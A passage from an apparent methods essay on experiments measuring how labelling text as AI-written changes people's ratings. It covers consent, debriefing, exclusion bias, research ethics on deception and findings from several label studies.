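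UNC Charlotte's *Exemption Category 3 Guidance* (2023) allows researchers to withhold information only if it is unlikely to affect people's willingness to take part. Researchers must still disclose risks and make clear that participation is voluntary, and they can't mislead people about anything that might seriously upset them. Most raters would probably still take part if they knew that AI had written a short answer about contract law. This is less clear for novelists or translators, some of whom refuse to work on AI at all. If a company plans to train a model on the ratings, it should say so on the sign-up page, even if raters then guess that the study is about AI.

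An instruction such as "help us detect AI" changes the rater's task. A rater who is trying to spot AI looks for stock phrases and dashes, and may miss that an answer leaves out an exception to a legal rule. They may also choose whichever answer seems more human because they think the researchers want that.

Raters should get the same instructions in every arm until the labels appear, and they should consent before the software assigns them to an arm. If only the labelled arms mention AI at sign-up, people who dislike AI can avoid those arms, and the groups are no longer comparable.

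### The closing questions, in order

After the last choice, a rater could go through these steps, one screen at a time and with no way back:

1. What do you think this study was about?
2. Did anything seem odd or unclear?
3. Did you think about who or what wrote the answers? If so, when did you start?
4. An AI wrote one of these two answers. Which one do you think it was, and how sure are you?
5. What did the labels on the last pair show?
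6. Did you believe them?
7. The researchers disclose the purpose of the study and the true authors, and offer the rater the chance to withdraw their data.

Blind raters skip the fifth and sixth questions. For everyone else, the fourth screen shows the pair without labels.

Each question reveals more than the one before. A rater who mentions AI in reply to the first question thought of it unprompted, but after the third question, the same reply could be a response to the hint. The fourth question reveals that AI was involved, so it can't come earlier, and its answers supply the source guesses for the blinding index. The question about what the labels showed comes before the one about belief, because a rater who never noticed the labels might otherwise claim to have believed them. The disclosure has to come last because people who have just learned of a trick may say they knew all along.

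Social psychologists call this a funnel debriefing. The usual reference is John Bargh and Tanya Chartrand's 2000 guide to research on priming, in which earlier cues influence people's behaviour without their noticing. Hamilton College's *Debriefing Procedure* similarly teaches experimenters to probe gently for suspicion, explain the deception gradually, and then give the study's true purpose.

The "when" in the third question addresses a problem Page (1969) raised about experiments on how people acquire attitudes. Participants who could later describe the experimenter's scheme had shown the strongest effects, but they might have worked it out before rating anything, or only afterwards, by thinking about their own ratings. Page suggested asking them exactly when they had worked it out. If a rater first thought of AI during the closing questions, that thought didn't influence their choices.

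People also keep quiet about what they know. In a 1998 study by Sagarin, Rhoads and Cialdini, an accomplice gave participants the answer to a task, and only one of 81 admitted it later. So the number of raters who report suspicion is best read as a minimum. Many researchers don't report asking about suspicion. In a review of the 2017 issues of a leading social psychology journal, described by the Association for Psychological Science, only 31 of 348 experimental manipulations were followed by such a question.

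### When raters miss or disbelieve the label

The fifth and sixth questions are the manipulation check. They detect raters who overlooked the label and raters who read it but didn't believe it. Todasco and Cesare recruited 300 people for their short-story experiment, and 14.3% of them couldn't identify the author line they had been shown. All but one of those 43 people correctly answered a question about the plot, so most had read the story but hadn't taken in the author line.

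Dropping raters who fail the check on whether they noticed the label can make the arms unequal, even though a label can't influence someone who never noticed it. Wilson, Westgate and Aronson (2025), in *The Art of Experimentation in the Laboratory and Online*, call random assignment "the great equalizer", but the failures happen after assignment and may depend on the arm. If they do, dropping those raters can remove different kinds of people from different arms.

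Suppose labels have no effect on anyone. The correct-label and swapped-label arms each have 100 careful readers, 30 of whom choose the AI answer, and 100 skimmers, 50 of whom choose it. The AI share is 40% in both arms, so the label gap is zero. Everyone in the correct-label arm believes the labels, so the analyst drops no one from it. In the swapped-label arm, 60 of the careful readers notice that the "human" answer reads like a chatbot's, and the analyst drops them for disbelieving the label. If their preferences are typical of careful readers, 40 careful readers remain, 12 of whom chose the AI answer, along with the 100 skimmers. The AI share in that arm rises to 62 out of 140, or 44.3%, and the analyst reports a label gap of 4.3 points that is due entirely to the exclusions.

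In the short-story experiment, 27% of the people who read one of the two stories under the human author's name failed the check, compared with 12% of everyone else. Todasco and Cesare excluded everyone who failed, as planned, but setting an exclusion rule in advance doesn't keep the remaining groups comparable. The group that lost the most people had the highest average rating of the six. That may be a coincidence, but if people who remember an author's name also tend to enjoy stories more, the exclusions helped raise that average.

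In an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, excluding readers who disbelieved the authorship label increased its estimated effect. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans a message supporting a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and attributed it to an AI model, a human policy expert or nobody. Of the readers given the human label, 10.7% disbelieved it, compared with 5.4% of those given the AI label. With all readers included, the AI label made the message 1.04 points less persuasive than the human label on a scale of 0 to 100 (p = 0.27). Without those who disbelieved the label, the difference was 1.82 points (p = 0.063).

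The larger figure isn't necessarily more accurate, even though it comes from people who believed what they were told. The published estimates allow a rough calculation of how the excluded people differed from the rest. The group without a label kept all its members, so it can serve as a baseline. Relative to that group, average persuasion rose by about 0.6 points in the human-label group after the exclusions and fell by about 0.2 in the AI-label group. So the people who doubted the human label had been persuaded less than the rest of their group, by roughly 5 points, and those who doubted the AI label had probably been persuaded more. Believing that an AI wrote the message may have made it less convincing. But people may equally have decided that an unconvincing message must be by an AI, in which case excluding the doubters widens the gap artificially.

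A safer main result includes every rater assigned to an arm, whatever their answers to the check. Medical researchers call this an *intention-to-treat* analysis. The study should also report the failures separately for each arm, and can add the result without those raters as a secondary figure. Excluding raters based on questions asked before the labels appear is much less of a problem, because the labels can't have affected the answers. Gallegos and colleagues dropped participants based on an attention check in the closing questionnaire, where the labels could have affected the answers.

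Researchers who want the effect among believers can estimate it without dropping anyone. Let *c* be the fraction of raters who believe the correct labels and *s* the fraction who believe the swapped ones. If everyone else chooses as though there were no labels, and the labels shift believers by *b* points on average in either arm, then

label gap = (*c* + *s*) × *b*

With a label gap of 14 points, *c* = 0.95 and *s* = 0.80, the labels shift believers by 14 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 8 points, not the 7 given by halving the gap. The formula fails if disbelievers react against the label, for example by marking down an answer because they think someone has lied about it.

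### Rating the same text before and after disclosure

Some researchers test how disclosing AI use changes people's ratings. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues recruited 264 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Participants read a text, rated its supposed author on 27 statements about qualities such as trustworthiness and competence, and then learned that an AI had generated or edited a given percentage of it. The screen highlighted the affected sentences, and participants rated the author again. Three people withdrew when they learned the study's purpose. The other 261 each judged four of 18 texts, which included an apology letter, a news report and a poem. The analysis used 990 of these evaluations.

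GPT-4o had in fact written all the texts, with light human corrections. The researchers picked the disclosed percentage at random, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

Ratings generally fell after the disclosure, and fell further when the stated percentage of AI involvement was higher. This held for all five qualities measured (p < 0.001 for each). Trustworthiness dropped almost twice as steeply as competence, with slopes of −3.24 and −1.77, where each quality was scored as the total of six statements. Trust in the author and the author's likability fell more for personal messages, such as a letter to a friend in hospital, than for factual texts. One participant wrote that using even a little AI for an apology made its sincerity doubtful. Participants who were told the figure was 0% wrote 58 comments about the absence of AI, many of them praising the author's skill or sincerity.

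The fall in each person's ratings is weaker evidence of bias than a difference between randomly assigned groups would be. Someone who rates an author, learns one new fact and then gets the same 27 statements again can easily guess that the fact is supposed to matter. Ratings may also change the second time regardless of what raters are told. Suppose that raters give an answer 5.0 out of 7, learn that an AI wrote it, and then give it 4.6. If a second group rates the answer twice without learning anything new and goes from 5.0 to 4.8, only half of the first group's 0.4-point fall is due to the disclosure. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues had no such group. Their 0% condition comes closest, but raters who were told "0% AI" also learned something new, and they apparently welcomed it.

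The participants also rated four texts in turn, with a disclosure after each. From the second text onwards, they could expect to hear about AI, so suspicion may have affected even their "before" ratings.

Because the percentages were assigned at random, drift alone can't explain why people who heard "90%" lowered their ratings more than people who heard "10%". But a higher number is also a stronger hint that ratings ought to fall. Randomly assigning people to groups that see different labels, and having each group rate a text only once, avoids asking anyone to reconsider. It also removes the earlier rating, which people might change too little because they want to be consistent.

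The participants judged a person who had supposedly used AI, not the quality of the text. A reader can think less of someone for having AI write an apology and still find the apology well written.

### What the rules require of false labels

Swapping labels means telling raters something false, which needs a stronger justification than giving them an incomplete description. The American Psychological Association's ethics code (APA, 2017) allows deception only if the study has significant expected value and no honest method would work. Psychologists must explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably when the participant finishes and at the latest when data collection ends. They must also let participants withdraw their data and take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they know participants have.

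A draft revision of APA's ethics code, APA (2024), keeps participants' right to withdraw their data and researchers' duty to explain the deception. The draft was still under discussion in August 2026, when APA's convention included a session on it, according to APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*. The code binds psychologists, and many label studies are by computer scientists, but it's a reasonable standard for anyone who deceives people for research.

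US federal rules exempt some studies of "benign behavioral interventions" from ordinary ethics review. According to MRDC's *Exemptions 45 CFR 46 104*, a copy of the rule from a US Army medical research command, such an intervention must be brief, harmless and painless, and researchers must have no reason to expect that people will find it offensive or embarrassing. Choosing between labelled answers surely qualifies. But researchers who deceive participants about the nature or purposes of the research can use the exemption only if the participants agree beforehand to being unaware or misled.

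Guidance by a federal advisory committee, HHS (2017), includes an example of a study that qualifies for the exemption. Restaurant customers agree to fill in a survey and are told that some aspects of the research will be revealed only at the end. The researchers then vary whether customers see a suggested tip. In another example, a simulated dating app rejects every student. That study doesn't qualify, even if the students agreed to some secrecy, because the rejection may humiliate them.

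The committee treats the restaurant study as deception even though nobody told the customers anything false. On that reading, a blind arm that conceals the role of AI also needs raters' prior agreement to qualify. One sentence at sign-up is enough, such as "We will explain some aspects of this study only at the end, and some information may be misleading until then." This may make raters a little warier, but it does so in every arm.

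Researchers who can't include such a sentence can still apply for ordinary review. According to Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception*, an ethics board may approve incomplete consent if the risk is minimal, participants' rights aren't harmed, the study couldn't practicably be done otherwise, and participants are fully debriefed whenever possible.

Published studies vary in how well they meet these standards. The table includes three that attributed AI-written texts to invented humans and one that used a true label swap.

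| Study | False information | Ethics review | Reported disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human Bias in the Face of AI* | Both labels in the swapped-label arm | Exempt as a benign intervention | None mentioned |
| Todasco and Cesare | A human author, "J. Taylor" | University board approved it | Debriefing at the end |
| Gallegos and colleagues | A human policy expert | University board approved it | Purpose and true authorship |
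| Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues | AI percentages below 100% | University board approved it | Purpose, after the first ratings |

*Human Bias in the Face of AI* says workers were told that their anonymous responses would be used for data analysis, but it doesn't mention any agreement to be misled. It argues that the swapped labels raise no ethical concern because the study was brief, carried minimal risk and couldn't have worked if workers had known who wrote the texts. The last point is a good reason to withhold the true authorship until workers have chosen, but not to withhold it afterwards. The committee's guidance doesn't distinguish between misleading people about a text and misleading them about "the nature or purposes of the research". Relying on that distinction to argue that the exemption's condition doesn't apply seems risky when one sentence would solve the problem.

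Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues revealed their purpose partway through and let participants leave with full pay, which is more than most studies do. But their disclosure was false whenever it put the AI's share of the writing below 100%, and their description of the procedure mentions no later correction, so participants who admired an author for writing without AI may still believe that author exists.

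If responses are anonymous, nobody can find a rater's data a week later, so the option to withdraw it has to come on the final screen, before the rater submits. Withdrawals, like dropouts, can unbalance the arms, because raters who saw false labels have more reason to be annoyed. Withdrawals may well be rare, since only three of the 264 people in the Japanese study left when they learned its purpose.

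If researchers disclose the deception immediately, crowd workers can warn each other before the study ends. The APA code allows researchers to wait until they have collected all the data, but they then need a way to reach everyone. Never disclosing the deception also has drawbacks. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) point out that deception can make whole communities suspicious of research. Many label studies recruit from the same few websites, so a worker who feels tricked by one study may disbelieve the true labels in the next.

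If a label named a real person, the final screen should show each pair again with its true authors, because telling raters that "some labels were inaccurate" isn't enough. In the swapped-label arm of the Queneau experiment, raters read GPT-4's texts under the names of Raymond Queneau and Barbara Wright. Anyone who found those texts clumsy might think less of both writers. The label "J. Taylor" is less of a problem, because there is no real reputation to repair.

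Raters can also leave with false beliefs about the subject of the answers. In the contract law study, the professors flagged some human and some AI answers as harmful, and a layperson who chose one might act on it. The debriefing should correct any mistakes the researchers know of, in human and AI answers alike. Gallegos and colleagues reduced this risk by fixing factual errors in their messages before anyone read them. The messages still moved support for the policies by almost 10 points on average, and learning afterwards that an AI wrote the argument doesn't necessarily reverse that change.

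## How much an AI label changes judgements

Honest labelling accounts for half the label gap. That half was about 7 points when Haverals and Martin compared GPT-4 with Queneau, and 16 to 19 points in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*. Most other studies have found smaller effects or none. On a car sales site, an AI label made people more likely to contact a dealer.

### Answers to questions

In the Quora and Stack Overflow experiment, *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI*, each rater saw five random questions. Raters made 2,006 choices without labels and 1,773 with them, and they chose the AI answer 3.6 percentage points less often with labels. The margin of error on that drop would be about 3 points either way if every choice were independent, but it should be wider because each rater made several choices.

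Parshakov and colleagues write in their abstract that the preference for AI answers "diminishes significantly" when AI authorship is disclosed. The statistical significance comes from a regression with standard errors clustered by gender. Clustering needs dozens of groups to work properly, and gender gives only two or three. They also report that the label influenced men but not women, and that it influenced people who can program more than people who can't. Those findings use the same standard errors, so they deserve little weight.

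Length may explain part of the AI answers' lead. The human answers averaged 265 words, while the four models' averages ranged from 283 to 351. Length can't easily explain the drop, though, since both groups of raters chose from the same set of answers.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) tested the effect of source labels on medical advice, where a mistake can hurt someone. Researchers put randomised labels on answers written by doctors and answers generated by an AI. Lay people trusted the AI answers about as much as the doctors', even when the AI answers were inaccurate. Physicians also scored the answers, six of them blind to the source and others knowing it. Six people are too few to separate the effect of blinding from the scorers' individual habits.

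### Stories and poems

Raj, Berg and Seamans ran the largest set of experiments, sixteen on creative writing, between March 2023 and June 2024 (*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*). The experiments had 27,491 participants in total, according to Dolan (2026), *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. Each participant rated a poem or a short prose piece after reading that a human or an AI had written it. ChatGPT wrote the texts in all but the last experiment.

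The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross, Berg's business school. On a seven-point scale with an average rating of 5, that is about 0.3 points.

Raj and colleagues spent much of the series trying to remove the penalty, but changing the stories, the judging criteria or the way they presented AI did not reliably affect it. Their *Online Appendix* describes stories told in the first and third person, sad and happy stories, and stories about animals, aliens and robots. Some participants judged a text's artistry, and others its objective quality and coherence. Some first read an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities, and others saw an AI presented with a name, a gender and a picture.

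A few of these changes appeared to alter the penalty once. In one experiment the penalty was smaller for stories about aliens (p = 0.004 for enjoyment). When the researchers repeated it with 3,510 people, the penalty was no smaller for alien stories, and it was larger for the creativity and quality of stories about animals. Giving the AI a human name and face made the penalty larger among 864 people (p = 0.006), but not in two repeats with about 900 people each. A claim from a single study that labels affect only one kind of reader or text is therefore tentative and needs further testing.

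Describing the work as a collaboration didn't reduce the penalty either, and the penalty also applied to good human writing. In the last experiment, 1,572 people read short stories by humans that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition. Labelling the stories "AI" lowered their average appeal by 0.393 points compared with a human label, and labelling them "human using an AI model" lowered it by 0.390.

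Raj and colleagues favour the explanation that readers penalise AI writing because they find it less authentic. In every experiment that measured authenticity, controlling for it made the penalty no longer significant. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because participants rated authenticity after they had seen the label and read the text, and someone who enjoys a story less for any reason may also call it less authentic. In some of the experiments, controlling for perceived effort or for liking the author also removed the penalty.

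The null result in Todasco and Cesare's preregistered experiment doesn't contradict the series. Their readers' average rating was 4.2% lower with the AI label than with the human one. A fall of 6.2% would have been 0.29 points, well inside the 0.44-point margin of error. They would have needed about 370 readers per label for an 80% chance of detecting it, and they had 77 and 83. They also excluded recruits who couldn't recall the author line, although a real website would have such readers.

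Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University varied both the true author and the stated one, so their study also compares AI stories with human ones. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults in the published version each read one of six short stories, three written by humans and three by ChatGPT, and some of the labels were false. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports that the AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. But participants also rated a story higher when they believed a human had written it, as the preprint, *Bot or not*, had already found.

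The result about labels is more secure than the AI stories' lead. All six stories appeared under both labels, so the choice of stories doesn't favour either label, but that lead depends on which three human stories ChatGPT's were compared with. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes an earlier experiment that also varied the stated author independently of the true one. ChatGPT's stories scored slightly lower than the human ones in that experiment, and the AI label again lowered ratings whoever had written the story.

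### Arguments and news

Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling messages about public policy as AI-written rather than human-written made little difference to how readers responded. Few readers doubted the labels, so disbelief can't explain this result.

The title of Gallegos and colleagues' paper, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, is a little too strong. The AI label's estimated disadvantage was 1.04 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.89 points to a gain of 0.80. A loss of 2.89 points would be almost 30% of the messages' average effect. The researchers planned their sample to detect a difference of 3 points. A difference that large now looks unlikely, but a loss of 1 or 2 points remains quite possible.

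Compared with no label, the AI label made a difference of only 0.11 points. That comparison matters more for laws that require AI labels, because human writing would normally carry no label. Even without a label, 39% of readers thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

Age was the only exception among the five characteristics Gallegos and colleagues examined. Among older people, scores were 3.13 points lower with the AI label than with the human label (p = 0.044 after correction for multiple tests). This finding needs a second study, given what happened when the studies behind the results about aliens and humanised AI were repeated.

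British readers reacted to an AI label on a news article. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt surveyed 3,861 adults in mid-2024. They drew the sample at random from postal addresses, so it represents the population better than a group of paid online volunteers would. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence naming ChatGPT as the author.

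The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale (p < 0.001) and interest in the policy by 0.096 on a four-point scale. Support for the policy barely changed (−0.022, p = 0.62), and concern about misinformation in general didn't change.

The BBC layout complicates the accuracy result because readers who saw no label probably assumed that BBC journalists had written the article. The label therefore changed the apparent author from a trusted news organisation to a chatbot, and the penalty might be smaller for an article from an unknown website.

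Half of the participants first read a short explanation of generative AI and its use in journalism. The explanation weakened the label's effect, although Wang and colleagues had expected it to strengthen it. The accuracy penalty was about 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. About half of the people asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so part of the penalty may have come from surprise.

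*The effects of perceived AI use on content perceptions* (Rae, 2024) measured opinions of a text separately from opinions of its author. Participants judged human-written news, travel writing, health information and jokes, believing that the creator was a human, a human with AI assistance or an AI. When they thought AI was involved, they felt more negative about the creator and less satisfied, but their judgements of the content itself didn't change.

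### What people do

People who rate AI writing lower may still use it. Raj and colleagues tested this in one experiment by letting participants give up a ten-cent bonus to read another text. The label made no significant difference to whether they did. This was a weak test, however, because the plain AI label hadn't significantly lowered the text's appeal in that experiment either. Martin Abel of Bowdoin College, who studied how much people will pay for creative writing, also questions whether people act on their wish to favour human authors.

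In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues report a field experiment with far higher stakes, run from November 2024 to August 2025 on a car sales site in Asia where the average car cost about $62,000. They randomly assigned 152,634 users to see either a summary of customer reviews or no summary. Some summaries listed a car's strengths and weaknesses, and others listed only its strengths. Each kind was labelled "AI-Generated", labelled "Human Editor-Generated" or left unlabelled. Each of the seven groups had about 22,000 users, and the users looked at about 70,000 cars in total.

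| Summary | Label | Dealer appointments per 1,000 cars viewed | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | – | 24.9 | 60 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | None | 25.1 | 70 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | Human | 24.1 | 97 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | AI | 29.7 | 38 |
| Strengths only | None | 27.0 | 85 |
| Strengths only | Human | 27.0 | 110 |
| Strengths only | AI | 24.7 | 87 |

On summaries with both strengths and weaknesses, the AI label raised appointments by 18% and cut purchases by almost half, from 70 to 38. The fall in purchases is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although the counts are small.

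Choi and colleagues think the AI label made the summaries more believable. Buyers may have assumed that an AI had read every review, and so taken the strengths seriously enough to contact a dealer and the weaknesses seriously enough not to spend $62,000. If so, the label reduced sales because people trusted the text more, which is the reverse of an AI penalty. This explanation is a guess, because the experiment didn't measure trust, but it shows why a fall in purchases doesn't necessarily mean that buyers had a low opinion of the writing.

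Choi and colleagues also say that the AI label boosts purchases when a summary lists only strengths. The counts don't support that, since there were 87 purchases with the label and 85 without it. The boost appears only when these AI-labelled summaries are compared with AI-labelled summaries that mention weaknesses, and the text differs between those two groups.

The human label's effect is more consistent. Across both kinds of summary, users who saw it made 207 purchases, compared with 155 by those who saw no label. This fits the "human favoritism" Zhang and Gosline proposed, though the label's wording, "Human Editor", also suggests a professional.

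### An average of 440 effects

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) conducted a meta-analysis of how consumers respond to AI compared with humans, covering 440 effects from 172 studies with 76,142 participants. They express each effect as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual responses. A negative *d* means that people responded less favourably to AI.

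The average effect was −0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to −0.14. With an effect of that size, a random person judging the human option would rate it higher than a random person judging the AI option would rate theirs about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the option made no difference.

The average effect does not reliably predict the effect in any one study. Zehnle and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new study would usually fall between −1.20, a severe penalty for AI, and 0.78, a large advantage.

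The effect was −0.27 when the human was an expert and about zero (0.01) when the human was not. It was −0.38 in studies where the same people judged both AI and human options, and −0.19 where separate groups judged each. In most correctly labelled pairwise comparisons with reference answers, the same rater judges an expert's work and an AI's, so both results suggest a larger effect than average in these tests.

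In studies since 2020, the effect of an AI label on judgements of things like competence was close to zero (0.02), but it was still −0.17 for feelings and −0.19 for behaviour.

These comparisons are between different studies, which weren't randomly assigned to use experts. Studies with expert humans may also have involved more serious decisions, for instance, and Zehnle and colleagues found a somewhat larger average penalty for those. Their data also end in 2023. Almost half of the effects concern "algorithms", and others concern robots or automated assistants, so few of the participants were judging an answer from a modern chatbot. People who dislike having an algorithm pick their investments may not mind an AI-written paragraph that they can read and judge for themselves.

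### Why the results differ

Some of the spread comes from the units, because a fall of 0.2 on a seven-point scale looks much smaller than a fall of 7 percentage points in the AI share. The two can be compared if we assume that raters choose whichever answer they would have rated higher, and that their opinions of the two answers vary independently. A *d* of −0.21 then lowers the AI share from 50% to about 44% for two equally good answers. The same method converts each study's shares into an approximate *d*.

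| Study | Type of judgement | Approximate *d* |
|---|---|---|
| *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It’s AI* | Choice | −0.14 |
| Todasco and Cesare | Rating | −0.14 |
| Zehnle and colleagues | Average of many types | −0.21 |
| Haverals and Martin | Choice | −0.25 |
| *Human Bias in the Face of AI* | Choice | −0.6 to −0.7 |

Apart from the last row, where some workers may not have read closely, these studies agree fairly well, whether people chose or rated.

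Choosing doesn't always strengthen the effect of a label. In *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (2023), disclosing the source narrowed the gap between ratings of AI and human messages but didn't significantly change how participants ranked them. The researchers suspect that ranking all 30 messages was too much work. Choosing between two answers is much easier, so this result may not apply to it.

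There is limited evidence for the popular explanation that people accept AI for facts and reject it in matters of taste. Raj and colleagues found the same penalty whether participants judged artistry or objective quality. Zehnle and colleagues' averages were −0.26 for subjective tasks and −0.19 for objective ones, a difference well within sampling error. The British readers also marked down a news article on its accuracy, which is a factual judgement.

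The label's effect seems to depend more on whether people are judging the text or what it describes. The label lowered the British readers' opinion of the article but not of universal basic income. Gallegos and colleagues also measured opinions of policies and found little effect. Readers can distrust a writer and still be persuaded by the argument. A rater who picks the better of two answers is judging the text, where label effects are more common.

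The wording of the label probably also matters. Gallegos and colleagues credited their messages to an "expert AI model", which may have offset some of the doubt that "AI" alone would cause. Haverals and Martin's human label named a published author. Yet in most of the creative writing experiments, the supposed human was only "a participant in a prior study", and the AI label still lowered ratings. That is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis, in which the penalty disappeared when the human wasn't an expert. Perhaps people want poems to be written by a human, expert or not, but care less about whether a human sorts their job applications.

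People's stated preferences may not predict how they judge labelled texts. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* said they strongly preferred comments by a human, or by a human with AI assistance, because a person remained accountable and the AI only helped with things like clarity. But when Raj and colleagues put a similar AI-assistance label on short stories, readers penalised the stories as much as those labelled as written by AI alone. Readers may accept AI help more readily with comments than with stories, or they may be more tolerant of it in principle than when judging an actual text.

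Averages can also hide opposite reactions. In Todasco and Cesare's study, how positive readers felt about AI strongly predicted whether they would recommend a story labelled as AI-written, but was a much weaker predictor for a story labelled as human-written (p = 0.006 for the difference). Based on the published figures, readers one standard deviation more negative than average preferred the human-labelled stories by roughly 1.1 points out of 7. Among readers one standard deviation more positive than average, the preference disappeared or slightly reversed. Samples of AI enthusiasts and novelists could therefore give opposite results with the same texts and labels.

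Familiarity with AI is different from liking it. Raj and colleagues found no consistent link between the penalty and how well participants knew AI tools. *LLM or Human?* describes readers who value language models but insist on disclosure, enthusiasts who care less about disclosure, and sceptics who still see a role for AI in research. Asking raters only how often they use a chatbot would miss most of these distinctions.

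The year of a study may matter too. In the meta-analysis, the average effect shrank from −0.42 in 2015–2019 to −0.12 from 2020 on, though the kinds of AI studied also changed. The British experiment suggests that even a short explanation can reduce the surprise of an AI label. But Raj and colleagues used a similar procedure for fifteen months after ChatGPT became popular, and the penalty was still there at the end. Their last data are from June 2024, so repeating the prize-winning stories experiment with today's readers would be an inexpensive way to find out whether the penalty has faded.

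## When a label effect counts as a bias

A label gap shows that raters took the stated author into account. Whether they were wrong to do so depends on why the label changed their judgments.

Raters may use the label as evidence of whether an answer contains errors they can't find, since some authors make more of these errors than others. This is a mistake only if the raters have the facts about the authors wrong. Raters may also value human authorship itself, for the effort, experience or accountability behind it, and that may not be a mistake. Finally, the label may lead raters to misjudge the text itself, so that the same sentence seems clumsy under one label and graceful under another, which is always a mistake.

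### A reasonable preference for the expert

In an invented example, a rater must pick the more accurate of two answers about drug interactions, one by an AI and one by an expert. The answers look equally good. In the past, 20% of the AI's answers to such questions contained a serious error, compared with 10% of experts' answers.

Suppose that careful reading exposes half of all errors, whoever made them, and never raises a false alarm. The rater has found nothing wrong with either answer. By Bayes' rule, the chance that each is wrong anyway is

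AI: (0.20 × 0.5) / (0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80) = 11.1%

expert: (0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) = 5.3%

Reading has roughly halved both risks, but the AI answer is still about twice as likely to be wrong. A careful rater should therefore choose the expert's answer, and should do so every time two answers look equally good. If all raters reasoned like this, the AI share for such pairs would be 0% with correct labels and 100% with swapped labels. That is a label gap of 100 points, the largest possible, without any bias. (Raters in the swapped-label arm would pick the riskier answer, but only because the researchers had misled them.)

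The label should still carry only limited weight. The AI's error rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and the expert's 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so the AI answer starts with 2.25 times the expert's odds of being wrong. If something on the page, such as an accurate quotation from the official guidance, cuts that ratio by a factor of more than 2.25, the rater should switch to the AI answer. A rater who believes that AI gets 40% of these questions wrong would need evidence that cuts the ratio by a factor of more than 6. That rater is right that AI errs more often, but will still reject some AI answers that were more likely to be correct than the expert's.

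### When the error rates reverse

Now suppose that a new AI system gets 10% of the questions wrong, while the experts, answering in a hurry, get 20% wrong. A rater who still believes the old figures will keep choosing the expert's answer, with an 11.1% risk of error instead of 5.3%. That belief is now a bias, even though it used to be reasonable and the rater is as careful as before.

In the contract law study with sixteen professors, judges flagged about 12% of their colleagues' answers as harmful and 3.5% of the AI answers. If the flags are a fair guide to errors, an "AI" label on one of those answers should have counted in its favour. But the professors wrote in three minutes, and they might have done much better with an hour and a library. Error rates depend on the system, the writers and the questions, so a general impression of AI's reliability isn't enough to show that a label effect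 is a bias.

Economists face the same problem when they study discrimination. They usually ask whether an employer dislikes a group or correctly believes that its members are less productive on average. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) add the possibility that the employer's belief is wrong. They reviewed almost three decades of economics papers on discrimination and found that fewer than 7% allowed for mistaken beliefs in their analysis.

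Their own experiment shows how much it can matter. They had 589 people answer 50 maths questions, then asked 577 others to act as employers and make wage offers based on short profiles. The employers offered Indians 2.1 cents more than Americans, on offers of around 31 cents, although the Americans had done slightly better, with an average of 37.0 correct answers against 36.4. When asked, the employers guessed that Indians had scored 2.7 points higher, which is enough to explain the whole wage gap. Once they learned the true averages, they changed their offers in the direction the correction implied. An analyst who assumed that the employers had known the averages from the start would instead have concluded that they disliked Americans.

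If AI and human answers are equally accurate, a label gap may come from raters' outdated idea of how often AI is wrong rather than from a dislike of AI.

### Caring who wrote it

Someone may prefer a friend's awkward letter of condolence to a polished one from a chatbot, partly because the friend took the time to write it. A patient may likewise want advice from a doctor who will have to answer for it. For these people, the author is part of what they are choosing, so measuring the quality of the text can't show that their preference is mistaken.

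Much of the evidence for such preferences comes from research on empathy. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which over 6,000 people in total rated the same kind of message as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had sent it. The effect came mainly from messages that emphasised shared feeling and care, as one would expect if people want somebody to actually feel something.

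Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose whether a human or an AI replied to them. In the first of four studies, 152 participants imagined themselves in 20 distressing situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and received a reply that really came from that source. Undergraduates had written the human replies, and GPT-4o had written the AI replies. Across the four studies, participants preferred the human source, but when they chose AI, they rated its replies as better and as showing more effort.

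These people chose before reading, so some may have picked the human deck because they wrongly expected a better reply, not because they valued a human reply for its own sake. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, reports that people still prefer human empathy when they have to wait for it. Their willingness to wait shows that the preference isn't just politeness towards the researchers, though people would also wait for a reply they wrongly expected to be better.

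This defence is weaker for raters in a typical comparison study. They judge anonymous answers to someone else's question, so they have no relationship with the author and nobody to hold accountable. Raters can also credit a human with effort that no human made, as when Todasco and Cesare's readers guessed that a story written by Claude had taken 148 minutes to write.

### The missing letter

A label effect is harder to defend when raters can check for themselves what they are judging. For example, one Queneau exercise bans the letter *e*, and only GPT-4's version breaks the rule. Haverals and Martin asked both people and 13 AI models to choose between the versions, and the table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's.

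| Raters | Blind | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
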